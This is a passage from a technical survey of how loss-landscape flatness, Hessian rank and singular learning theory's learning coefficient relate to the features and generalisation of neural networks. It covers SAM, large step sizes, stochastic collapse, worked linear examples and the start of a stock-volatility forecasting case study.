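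In Matveev and colleagues' image experiments, the networks with the smallest norm never had the lowest test error. On the MNIST subset with squared error, test error was clearly lowest at intermediate step sizes. On CIFAR-10, this pattern was weaker with the usual classification loss and absent with squared error. These results are compatible with the advantage of weight decay that Liang and colleagues found, because these experiments changed only the step size and added no penalty on the weights. The step size may also affect test error in ways that neither norm nor sharpness captures.

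Simon and colleagues list the edge of stability as one of the simple empirical laws of deep learning. They also give the way step size regularises sharpness as an example of how theory can isolate the effects of training settings. It is still unclear how a limit on curvature changes the features that deep networks learn. Even in a one-input ReLU network, a bound on total bending does not determine whether the bends come mostly from a few hidden units or are spread across many.

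## How the width of a minimum counts independent features

The smoothness bounds for ReLU networks use a formula for the Hessian at an exact fit. In 2022, researchers used the same formula in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, to argue that the width of a minimum reflects what a network computes. They argued that a minimum has more flat directions when the network relies on fewer independent features.

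### From output gradients to flat directions

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the network's output on training example i with respect to the weights. If the loss is half the squared error, averaged over n examples, its Hessian is

H = (1/n) Σ [gᵢgᵢᵀ + (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇²f(xᵢ)]

At an exact fit every error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is zero, so only the first term remains. The curvature along a direction v of length 1 is then

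vᵀHv = (1/n) Σ (gᵢ · v)²

This sum is zero only if every gradient is at right angles to v, in which case a small move along v leaves all the training outputs unchanged to first order. If r of the gradients are linearly independent and the rest are combinations of them, the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues, and a network with N weights has N − r flat directions.

We can arrange the gradients in a table with one column for each training example and one row for each weight. Any table has as many independent rows as independent columns, so r counts both. The independent columns correspond to training examples that affect the weights in independent ways. Each row records how one weight's influence on the output varies from example to example. If we call each row a feature, r is also the number of independent features. In a linear model, each weight's influence is the input it multiplies, so the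 features are the inputs themselves.

The feature-based version of the argument appeared in August 2022, and *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) developed it for deep networks. The entry of H for two weights is the average product of their features over the training set. If the features are uncorrelated, each eigenvalue is the average square of one feature, so the width of the minimum depends on the size of the features as well as their number. A large feature makes the loss steep in one direction, and a feature that duplicates others adds a flat direction.

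### Two inputs that always agree

Take the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and four training inputs: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (−1, −1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). The true rule is 2x₁ + x₃, but x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example. The Hessian has rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Its eigenvalues are 2 along (1, 1, 0), 1 along (0, 0, 1) and 0 along (1, −1, 0).

The weights (1 + t, 1 − t, 1) fit all four examples for any value of t. The table compares some of these fits.

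| Weights | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Prediction for (1, 1, 0) | Prediction for (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| (101, −99, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 200 |

As with the linear model in the first section, all the exact fits have the same width, so width can't be used to choose between them. They give the same output whenever x₁ = x₂, but only (2, 0, 1) follows the true rule when x₁ and x₂ differ. The flat direction shows only that x₁ and x₂ can't be distinguished using the training data.

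Bushnaq and colleagues consider whether such free weights matter outside the training data, and point out that weight decay pushes these weights towards zero, so the network ignores variation absent from that data. In the example, weight decay favours t = 0, and so does gradient descent started from zero. The prediction for (1, −1, 0) is then 0, which is sensible if the difference between x₁ and x₂ is noise but wrong under the true rule.

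Sometimes the data separate two features only weakly. If x₁ and x₂ had opposite signs in one example out of 200, the curvature along (1, −1, 0) would be 0.01. The training set would still determine the right weights, but gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 would need about 139 steps to halve the error in that direction, compared with one step along (0, 0, 1).

### Information that the network discards

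Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, counted the dimensions of the set of weights that fit the training data. Each example normally removes one dimension, so n examples leave N − n of the N dimensions of parameter space. An example whose gradient is a linear combination of the other examples' gradients need not remove a dimension. Hebbar expected training to reach a solution set with more dimensions from a larger region of parameter space.

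Hebbar attributes dependent gradients to the network discarding information. If several inputs produce the same activations in some layer, all the weights after that layer have the same gradients on those inputs. Only the gradients of the earlier weights can differ, so if there are m earlier weights, at most m + 1 of the inputs' gradients are independent. ReLU units that output zero can also make the gradients of earlier weights zero.

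Harwani's two networks for the task y = x₁x₂ have the same Hessian trace but different numbers of independent gradients. With ten input entries and 100 examples, the memorising network has 100 independent gradients, because each example has its own hidden unit. In the generalising network, the hidden activations depend only on the signs of x₁ and x₂. Examples that share those signs use the same unit, and their gradients differ only in the eight entries for x₃ to x₁₀. Each of the four units therefore contributes at most nine independent gradients, for a total of at most 36.

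If both networks have 100 hidden units, and so 1,200 weights, the memorising network has 1,100 flat directions and the generalising one has at least 1,164. We can therefore tell the two networks apart by counting flat directions, but not by using the trace. Another training example would add a curved direction to the memorising network, while the generalising network would never have more than 36 curved directions.

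A reader of Hebbar's post remarked that dependent gradients may reflect redundant data rather than information the network has discarded. This is the case in the linear example, where the model has no hidden layer that could discard the difference between x₁ and x₂.

Bushnaq and colleagues identify sources of flat directions inside deep networks. If the activations of a layer with 100 units span only 90 dimensions on the training data, and the next layer has 50 units, then 10 × 50 = 500 combinations of the weights between them can change without affecting the network's outputs on that data. Linear dependence among the derivatives of the output with respect to a layer's inputs also produces zero eigenvalues. ReLU units that switch on for exactly the same examples create further flat directions, because changes to the next layer's weights can undo a mixing of their signals. Bushnaq and colleagues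 do not expect this list to be complete.

### Tests on very small networks

If training favoured solutions with the most flat directions, this should be easy to see in tiny networks. *Broad Basins and Data Compression* (2022) tested this on XOR, a task with four examples in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. For each network size, the researchers trained from 150 random starting points and counted the flat directions, measured as near-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian. The most common count was slightly below the maximum possible, and wider networks reached the maximum less often.

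Hebbar's own experiments, on networks with about 20 weights and four examples, also went against the prediction. The number of flat directions poorly predicted which solution training found. Networks with more weights were less likely to end with dependent gradients, although their generalisation varied less between runs.

One possible reason is that there are more of the less flat solutions. Near a minimum with r curved directions, the volume of weights with loss below ε is proportional to ε^(r/2). For ε = 0.01, removing one curved direction makes the volume ten times as large, if nothing else changes. Twenty separate minima with the extra direction would together have twice the volume of the flatter one. A comment on the XOR experiments points out that the sizes of the nonzero eigenvalues also matter, because they determine how wide a basin is away from its floor.

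### What the derivation does not establish

In the discussion of Hebbar's post, Spencer Becker-Kahn noted that the central result is a standard theorem about smooth functions. It uses nothing specific to neural networks, so Becker-Kahn thought it unlikely to yield a substantial conclusion about deep learning. Hebbar replied that the mathematics was only groundwork for the claim about discarded information. Becker-Kahn questioned that claim too. Hebbar argues that losing information makes gradients dependent, but does not show the converse. If losing information means only that the network cannot distinguish some inputs, the claim comes close to restating that the gradients are dependent.

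The calculation for Harwani's networks partly answers the first objection, because the limit of 36 depends on how ReLU units share examples. But Harwani built those networks by hand, so they are not evidence that training finds such solutions.

Flat directions also do not always imply a larger set of solutions. Suppose a model's output is w₁² + w₂² and the correct answer is 0. At (0, 0) the output's gradient is zero, so the Hessian of the loss has two flat directions, yet (0, 0) is the only exact fit. Hebbar acknowledged that dependent gradients allow a larger solution set but do not guarantee one. The derivation also suits regression better than classification, where the usual loss keeps falling as the weights grow and does not reach zero at any finite weights.

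*Why I stopped being into basin broadness* makes a different objection. The Hessian combines the derivatives of the loss with the Jacobian, the table of gradients that specifies how every output responds to every weight. The post dismisses the derivatives of the loss as uninformative, because they depend only on how the outputs compare with the labels, and argues that the Jacobian matters for generalisation. The Jacobian also gives the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool for modelling generalisation. The kernel's value for two inputs is the dot product of their gradients, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the prediction for the other.

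In the linear example, the gradient for (1, −1, 0) is at right angles to all four training gradients, so the kernel values are zero and training never changes the prediction for that input, whatever the starting weights. The trace and the number of flat directions don't show this. The Jacobian also misses some information. The post's example is an attention layer so saturated that no gradient passes through it, although its activations may still matter to the computation.

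### Minima that second derivatives cannot separate

A reader of the same post replied that singular learning theory already answers the objection. This theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. It replaces curvature with a measure of how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as we lower the loss we tolerate.

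If a single weight w has the loss w^(2k), the loss is below ε when |w| is below ε^(1/(2k)), so the low-loss interval has length 2ε^(1/(2k)). The exponent of ε, 1/(2k), is the learning coefficient, λ.

| Loss | Second derivative at 0 | Length of the interval with loss below 0.000001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 0.002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0.063 | 1/4 |
| w⁶ | 0 | 0.2 | 1/6 |

Second derivatives cannot distinguish w⁴ from w⁶, but the learning coefficient can. For a network, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient at a particular minimum by the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks,

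V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that is usually 1 in simple cases. When m is 1, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights if we halve an already small tolerance. This refines the description-length argument of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber.

If r directions are curved and the loss does not depend on the others, the coefficient λ is r/2 and gives the same information as the Hessian's rank. On the training loss, Harwani's memorising network has a coefficient of 50 and the generalising one has at most 18. λ differs from half the rank for the model with output w₁² + w₂². Its loss is ½(w₁² + w₂²)², so the Hessian at the minimum has rank 0. But the area where the loss is below ε is proportional to √ε, which makes λ ½.

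The coefficient also resolves the rescaling problem. In the network a · relu(wx), every exact fit of the example x = 1, y = 1 has λ = ½, including the two whose traces are 2 and 100.01. Lau and colleagues proved that smooth, invertible changes of the weights never alter the coefficient. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that such symmetries alone would be a dull technicality. He is interested because different regions of parameter space have different kinds of freedom, which reflect different ways of modelling the data.

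The reply addresses minima whose width second derivatives don't measure correctly, but the linear example is still ambiguous. Every exact fit in that example has two curved directions and one flat one, so λ is 1 whether the model uses x₁, x₂ or both.

In practice, the limit of vanishing loss can also be too strict. Consider the loss 0.01w² + w⁴. The coefficient is ½ because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero, but at losses well above 0.0001 the interval grows as it would for w⁴, with an exponent of ¼. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose measuring the exponent at a chosen loss, with the loss based on departures from the trained network's outputs instead of errors on the labels. Their effective parameter count is twice this exponent. They leave open how to choose the loss level.

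### The Bayesian preference for a low coefficient

After n examples, the negative logarithm of the Bayesian posterior probability near a solution is approximately

nLₙ + λ log n

up to a constant shared by all solutions, where Lₙ is the average training loss. If two solutions fit equally well and their coefficients differ by 1, the one with the lower coefficient is about n times as probable.

A solution with a lower coefficient can be more probable even if it fits the data less well. Suppose its loss is higher by 0.02 and its coefficient is lower by 5. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss reduces its log probability relative to the other solution by 20, but the lower coefficient increases it by 34.5, so it is more probable. With 5,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 42.6, so the other solution is more probable. The formula applies to large n and leaves out smaller terms, which may matter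 when a network has more weights than examples. The exponent also omits the constant c. Scherlis and Belrose estimated volume directly partly because they wanted to compare separate solutions.

SGD does not perform this Bayesian calculation. The volume hypothesis would connect the two, but no theorem shows that SGD reaches solutions in proportion to their Bayesian probability. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes the common approach of treating the neighbourhood of a trained network as a small Bayesian model. This approach lets researchers study the structure of a network that SGD has found, but it does not explain why SGD found it.

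### Learning coefficients of trained networks

Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. Their method adds noise to gradient descent while a weak pull keeps the weights near the solution, and it records the average rise in loss. Then

λ ≈ (n / log n) × average rise in loss

For a single weight with loss ½hw², the noise raises the loss by (log n)/2n on average, whatever the curvature h. The estimate is therefore ½, which is the correct value. In deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, the estimates matched the known values.

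When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimated coefficients and higher test accuracy. The true coefficients of such networks are unknown, so only comparisons between similar networks are informative. As in the studies of sharpness, the lower coefficients may not have caused the higher accuracy. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that estimates of the coefficient in the Pythia language models correlated closely with how far the networks could be compressed.

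The coefficient can also show when a network acquires new structure. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2024) tracked it in a language model with about three million parameters and divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient levelled off. The model first learned which words follow each other, then common longer phrases. Later it formed an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. In a second transformer, trained on regression problems, Hessian statistics did not clearly reveal the stage boundaries.

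*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) estimated the coefficient for individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier words to use. Heads with low coefficients ran simple algorithms such as induction or bracket matching, while those with high coefficients memorised particular phrases. An average over all the data can hide directions that matter only for certain inputs, so *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for parts of the weights that can be removed on some inputs without affecting the output.

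Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, applied the coefficient to a two-layer network with squared activations, trained on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds. After the network memorised its training set, the coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy improved. The Hessian trace followed the same path until grokking was over, but then rose while the coefficient continued to fall. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the network kept simplifying its representation while the remaining directions became steeper. This would fit the distinction between the number of features and their size.

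Cullen and colleagues' formulas support the account less well than these measurements do. For 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for the generalising one, the reverse of the order the account requires. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues note that the second would be lower if the network used fewer distinct units, but the order would reverse only if it used at most 343 of the 1,024. The final coefficient also grew in proportion to network width, although networks of every width learned to generalise, so it depends on more than the function learned.

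In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to change which of two rules a network learns by changing the coefficients. They trained transformers to recognise correctly nested strings of brackets. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A network could therefore fit the data by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets, much as the linear model could use x₁ or x₂. Accuracy on the excluded strings is close to 1 for a network that checks nesting and close to 0 for one that counts.

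Wang and Murfet estimated how individual training strings affect the coefficient of each rule, then added more strings of two kinds. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one type. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so the additions do not directly indicate which rule is right. The table gives results for 100 networks trained on each data set.

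| Training data | Change in coefficients | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Higher for nesting, almost unchanged for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

In both cases the networks shifted towards the rule whose relative coefficient had fallen. Wang and Murfet had chosen the "almost equal" strings to raise the coefficient of counting, but the strings worked in an unexpected way. The added strings also change the gradients throughout training, so they could favour one rule for reasons unrelated to the coefficient. Wang and Murfet describe the link between SGD and Bayesian probability as a hypothesis, which their results support but do not prove.

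## Flatness, low rank and sparse features

The learning coefficient measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights, so it gives only indirect evidence about the features a network uses. A more direct approach is to push training towards flat solutions and examine the resulting features. For linear networks with several layers, we can prove what the flattest solutions look like. For nonlinear networks, the evidence comes from experiments, most of them from 2022 and 2023.

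### Flat solutions and low-rank matrices

A linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, which is equivalent to multiplying it by a single matrix, M. The singular values of M measure how strongly it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. If M has low rank, the output depends on only a few combinations of the inputs, so rank is a simple count of the features in a linear network.

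Suppose we know some entries of a matrix and want to fill in the rest. A two-layer network writes the entry in row i and column j as lᵢ · rⱼ, the dot product of two trainable vectors. The gradient of this entry is rⱼ with respect to lᵢ, and lᵢ with respect to rⱼ. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the known entries, the Hessian trace at an exact fit is

Σ (‖lᵢ‖² + ‖rⱼ‖²)

with one term for each known entry. Take a 2 × 2 matrix in which three entries are 1 and the lower right one is missing. Any value for the missing entry fits the data. The table gives the lowest trace that any choice of vectors can achieve for four of these values.

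| Missing entry | Rank | Lowest trace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 8.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 6.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |

The flattest fit fills in a 1, which gives a rank-one matrix. Rescaling the vectors can raise the trace but cannot lower it below these values, so Dinh and colleagues' objection does not affect the comparison.

Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, derived the general rule. The inequality a² + w² ≥ 2|aw|, which limited the slope of a linear network in an earlier section, has a counterpart for matrices:

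‖L‖² + ‖R‖² ≥ 2 × (sum of the singular values of M)

where the rows of L and R are the vectors lᵢ and rⱼ. The sum on the right is the nuclear norm of M. The flattest fit minimises the nuclear norm of a reweighted M, in which rows and columns with more known entries count for more. Minimising this sum tends to set some singular values to exactly zero, much as minimising the sum of absolute weights sets individual weights to zero.

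However, the flattest fit does not always have the lowest possible rank. If the first row is (1, 2) and the second starts with 2, filling in the missing entry with 4 gives rank one and a lowest trace of 12. The flattest fit fills it in with 2, which gives rank two and a trace of 11.3.

Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended the result to networks of any depth. They assumed measurements that roughly preserve the size of rank-one matrices. For a network with L layers, the lowest trace is then nearly proportional to the nuclear norm raised to the power 2 − 2/L. A larger nuclear norm therefore means a larger trace, so the flattest fits have close to the smallest nuclear norm at every depth.

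The preference for low rank depends on the architecture. If every weight matrix is diagonal, the flattest fits minimise a sum of singular values each raised to the power 2 − 2/L. As the depth L grows, this approaches a sum of squares, which does not favour low rank. Gatmiry and colleagues explain that the Hessian trace of a full network differs because it also includes the curvature along off-diagonal weights, even where those weights are zero.

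### When low rank helps

Flat solutions generalise in these problems because the true matrix has low rank. Ding and colleagues studied measurements that are each a random weighted sum of all the matrix's entries. For a d × d matrix of rank r, on the order of rd such measurements are enough for the flattest fit to recover the matrix exactly, with high probability. When each measurement is a single entry, they proved only approximate recovery, although their experiments suggest that recovery is exact in this case too.

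The error bound of Gatmiry and colleagues shows how much depends on the true matrix, M*. With n random measurements of a d × d matrix, the squared error of the flattest fit is at most of order

(2d / n) × (nuclear norm of M*)²

ignoring logarithmic factors. If M* has r equal singular values, its squared nuclear norm is r times the sum of its squared entries. For a 100 × 100 matrix, the bound therefore becomes informative at around 200r measurements, ignoring constants. That is 400 measurements for rank 2 but 20,000 for rank 100, twice the number of entries in the matrix.

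In a one-layer model, gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared entries. This fit is no more accurate when the matrix being measured has low rank. With 2,000 measurements of the same matrix, the expected squared error is 80 per cent of the matrix's sum of squared entries, whatever its rank.

Even here, flatness is hard to separate from small weights. Ding and colleagues proved that the flattest fits also have nearly the smallest weights, and Matveev and colleagues suggest that flat minima may generalise well only because they lie close to the fits with the smallest nuclear norm. The theorems also describe the flattest fits but don't prove that a particular training run reaches one.

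### SAM in diagonal linear networks

*Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) analyses the path of training in a model where each weight is a difference of squares, u² − v². The task is to recover weights that are mostly zero from fewer examples than there are weights, and all the trained parameters start at the same value α. A small α favours sparse solutions, because gradient descent with very small steps then approaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. With a large α, it approaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

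They proved that SAM behaves approximately as if training had started from the smaller value

α × e^(−ρΔ)

where ρ is SAM's radius and Δ grows with the training loss added up along the path. If SAM perturbs the weights separately for each of n examples, Δ is typically about n times as large as when it perturbs them once for the whole training set. Suppose that α is 0.1 and there are ten examples. If separate perturbations reduce the effective starting value to 0.037, a single perturbation reduces it only to 0.090. In their experiment, SAM with separate perturbations generalised much better than gradient descent, while SAM with a single perturbation did about as well as gradient descent.

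This preference comes from the path SAM takes during training, not from the width of the final minimum. At an exact fit the gradient of every example is zero, so this version of SAM does not perturb the weights and can stop at any exact fit, wide or narrow. The sparse solution also happens to be flatter by the average measure of sharpness, which in a closely related model equals the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

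Flatter minima can also generalise worse in deep networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, SAM with batches of 1,024 images found a flatter minimum than SGD with batches of 128, but its test error was higher, at 6.80 per cent against 6.17.

A sparse solution can also use an unhelpful feature. In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) trained two-layer diagonal networks to classify a single example with input (1, 2). Under gradient descent, the network comes to rely on the second, larger input. One variant of SAM moves every weight by the same amount ρ before taking the gradient, so a positive weight w changes at a rate proportional to w − ρ. The weight grows if it starts above ρ and shrinks to zero if it starts below. With ρ = 1 and starting weights of 1.1 for the first input and 0.9 for the second, the network ends up using only the first, smaller input.

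Standard SAM eventually favours the larger input, as gradient descent does, if training drives the loss to zero. Earlier in training it can rely on the smaller input, which Moon and colleagues attribute to SAM dividing its perturbation by the length of the gradient.

### Large steps and sparse activations

The first experiments on deep networks in this line, in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022), used a common training schedule that keeps the step size large for a while and then cuts it. While the step size is large, the training loss levels off because the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss. The longer this plateau lasts, the better the network generalises after the cut.

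They propose that gradient noise simplifies the network during this phase. The noise is proportional to the features, and such noise tends to shrink whatever isn't needed to fit the data. We can see why by repeatedly multiplying a number by 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average outcome stays the same, but multiplying once by each leaves 0.75 of the number, so the number almost always shrinks towards zero.

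"SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features" measures sparsity as the average percentage of a layer's units that are active on a training image, counting units with a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. It reports results for a 100-layer DenseNet, a convolutional network, trained without weight decay on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Near the end of the network, typically 50 to 60 per cent of units were active by this measure with small steps, and 10 to 20 per cent with large ones. Test error also fell with large steps, from 60 to 35 per cent on CIFAR-100 in the basic setting. The paper leaves open whether the sparser features caused the improvement.

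In diagonal linear networks, SGD came close to the sparsest solution, but full-batch gradient descent did not generally reach it, even with large steps. Full-batch training with large steps can also reach flat minima that generalise badly, so gradient noise seems to have an effect here that flatness does not capture. Too much simplification is harmful. In a small regression task with 12 points, very large steps simplified the function so much that it no longer fitted all of them.

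### Feature rank under SAM

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023), from a related group, tests whether SAM has a similar effect. The researchers recorded a layer's activations on thousands of training images and counted the directions needed to account for 99 per cent of their variance. This count, the feature rank, is a form of effective rank. In ResNet-18 they measured it at the third of four blocks, because the features at the last block shrink to about one direction per class even without SAM.

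SAM lowered the feature rank of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Five pairs of published ImageNet networks, four of vision transformers and one of MLP-Mixers (a related design without attention), were also compared at three depths. The network trained with SAM had the lower rank in 14 of the 15 comparisons, by 3 to 47 per cent. In the exception, a Mixer layer, the rank was 301 without SAM and 477 with it.

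Rank and test error did not always rise and fall together. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for adaptive SAM, which scales its perturbations to the size of the weights.

| Radius | Test error, % | Feature rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.29 | 5,048 |
| 0.5 | 6.53 | 4,801 |
| 1 | 6.38 | 4,699 |
| 2 | 7.12 | 4,578 |
| 4 | 10.64 | 4,383 |

Rank and test error both fell as the radius increased to 1. At larger radii, rank kept falling, but test error rose well above its starting value.

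Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues then limited the rank directly, by narrowing the final layer of networks trained to match photographs with captions. This changed the error from 23.3 to 22.7 per cent in one direction of the search and from 22.2 to 22.9 per cent in the other. SAM lowered the original errors by 4.7 and 3.0 points. Low rank alone therefore does not explain SAM's advantage. Which feature directions a network keeps may still matter, since a narrow layer fixes their number in advance while SAM adapts it to the data.

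### How SAM switches units off

A small network shows how SAM can reduce rank. To first order, SAM lowers L + ρ‖∇L‖. For a single example with squared error, ‖∇L‖ is the size of the error multiplied by ‖∇f‖, the length of the output's gradient. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer,

‖∇f‖² = Σ hⱼ² + ‖x‖² Σ aⱼ²

where hⱼ is the output of hidden unit j, aⱼ is its outgoing weight and both sums run over the active units. Each SAM step therefore includes a push that lowers the output of every active unit. If the push makes a unit's input negative on every training example, the unit outputs zero on all of them and adds nothing to the feature rank.

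Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units to imitate one with three. SAM lowered the feature rank from 19 to 4, and with the largest radius only ten units were active on any training example. The weights grew as the radius increased, so SAM was not acting as weight decay.

This mechanism is closely related to flatness, because the average of ‖∇f‖² over the training examples is the Hessian trace at an exact fit. But the push is proportional to the error, so it is strongest early in training and disappears at an exact fit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's switching experiments suggest that SAM's benefit for test error instead comes late in training. On CIFAR-100, networks that used SAM for up to the first 70 per cent of training and then switched to ordinary training generalised no better than networks that never used it. Turning SAM on for only the last 10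 per cent improved test error. The comparison is indirect, since the rank could also have changed after each switch.

A low trace also does not guarantee a low rank. Harwani's memorising and generalising networks have the same trace, but the hidden features have rank 100 in the first and rank 4 in the second.

In deeper networks, switched-off units explain only part of the reduction in rank. In one version of ResNet-18, SAM with a large radius reduced the share of active units in the last block from 100 to 77 per cent. In a vision transformer, the number of active units did not fall, and the reduction in rank came mainly from the attention layers.

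SAM's effect on accuracy also depends on how it measures the size of its perturbation. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026) made the perturbation equally strong in all directions, like Muon's updates. On ImageNet, this helped most when the network was also trained with Muon, and least when it was trained with AdamW or SGD.

### Stochastic collapse

Gradient noise can also remove units when there is no wide minimum to attract the weights. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of state that SGD cannot leave. If a hidden unit's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias are all zero, their gradients are zero too, provided the activation function maps zero to zero. If two units in the same layer have the same incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias, they receive the same gradients and so stay identical. In both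 cases the network behaves like one with fewer units.

Near such a state the noise shrinks in proportion to the distance from it, as in the multiplication example, so it can pull the weights towards that state. The simplest case is a single weight θ with the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has minima at √μ and −√μ and a local maximum at θ = 0, with curvature −μ. If the noise has strength ζθ, the slope of the loss pushes a small θ away from zero at rate μ, and the noise pulls it back at rate ζ²/2. With μ = 1 and ζ = 1.5, the noise pulls at rate 1.125 and the slope pushes at rate 1, so the weight collapses to zero and stays there. Noise can therefore simplify a network by holding its weights at a point that is not a minimum of the loss.

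Chen and colleagues looked for the effect in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, using a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU. They counted a unit as vanished if its weights were below 10 per cent of the largest norm in its layer, and two units as identical if they differed by at most 10 per cent of their norms. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units. Batch size had no such simple effect, although in the theory smaller batches strengthen the noise, which strengthens the attraction.

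They also trained networks at a learning rate of 0.1 for different lengths of time before cutting it to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off after about 10,000 steps, but longer initial phases still led to higher final accuracy and fewer independent units. As in the DenseNet experiments, accuracy and the number of independent units changed together, but this does not prove that one caused the other.

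A linear model suggests how collapse could improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues analysed a two-layer network that learns a matrix from noisy examples. The network cannot learn a direction whose singular value in the data is below ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate and ζ is the strength of the noise. If ζ² = 10, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers this threshold from 0.5 to 0.05. The network can then learn directions with singular values between the two thresholds, but the corresponding weights start so close to zero that they take a long time to grow. This helps if those directions are mostly noise, but it also delays learning of weak, real signals.

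### Misleading cues and compressible networks

Large steps can also affect which of two available features a network relies on. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used training data with a simple cue that usually agrees with the label but doesn't help on the test set. In Colored MNIST, for example, the colour of a digit matches its label in 97.5 per cent of the training images. A network that relies on colour does well on the training images but badly on the test images, while one that recognises shapes does well on both.

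Across several architectures and data sets, higher learning rates raised test accuracy until training became unstable. Networks trained this way also kept more of their accuracy when researchers removed some of their units, and their individual units responded more specifically to the correct class. In a ResNet-18, a high learning rate matched or outperformed adaptive SAM, weight penalties and changes in batch size or momentum on these measures combined.

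Barsbey and colleagues attribute the robustness to confident mistakes. Networks usually learn the simple cue first and then misclassify the few examples that contradict it. High learning rates make the class scores grow quickly, which greatly increases the loss on these examples. For instance, a network might follow the cue in a two-class problem where 2.5 per cent of examples contradict it. If the network scores its predicted class z higher than the other, the loss is log(1 + e^z) on a contradicting example and log(1 + e^(−z)) on any other. At z = 1 the contradicting examples make up 10 per cent of the total loss, and at z = 5 they make up 95 per cent. The gradient then comes mostly from these examples, so training reduces the network's reliance on the cue.

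This explanation does not involve the width of the final minimum. In ResNet-18 experiments, test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from contradicting examples during training. The correlation supports the explanation, but a higher learning rate also changes many other things.

High learning rates instead worsened the accuracy of the CLIP networks discussed earlier on shifted data, probably because the networks lost useful pre-trained features. Pre-training alone does not explain the difference. Barsbey and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, and it did better with a high learning rate on photographs of faces in which hair colour was a misleading cue for gender.

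## Volatility forecasting: equal error, different functions

In most of the experiments on sparsity and rank, changing the optimiser changed test accuracy as well as the features, so the features may have differed only because one network had learned the task better. *Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Iannone and colleagues, March 2026, later revised) avoids much of this problem by comparing the functions that different optimisers learn on a task where they reach almost the same test error.

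### The task and the optimisers

The task is to forecast a stock's volatility, meaning how much its price will vary the next day. Cortesi and colleagues took the daily prices of S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2024 and estimated each day's variance from the opening price O, the high H, the low L and the closing price C:

σ² = ½(ln H/L)² − (2 ln 2 − 1)(ln C/O)²

If a stock opens at 100, moves between 99 and 102 and closes at 101, σ is about 2 per cent. Each network takes the logarithm of σ² for each of the last 100 trading days and predicts the next day's value. The networks were trained and tuned on about 2.29 million observations up to the end of 2019 and tested on 564,795 observations from May 2020 onwards.

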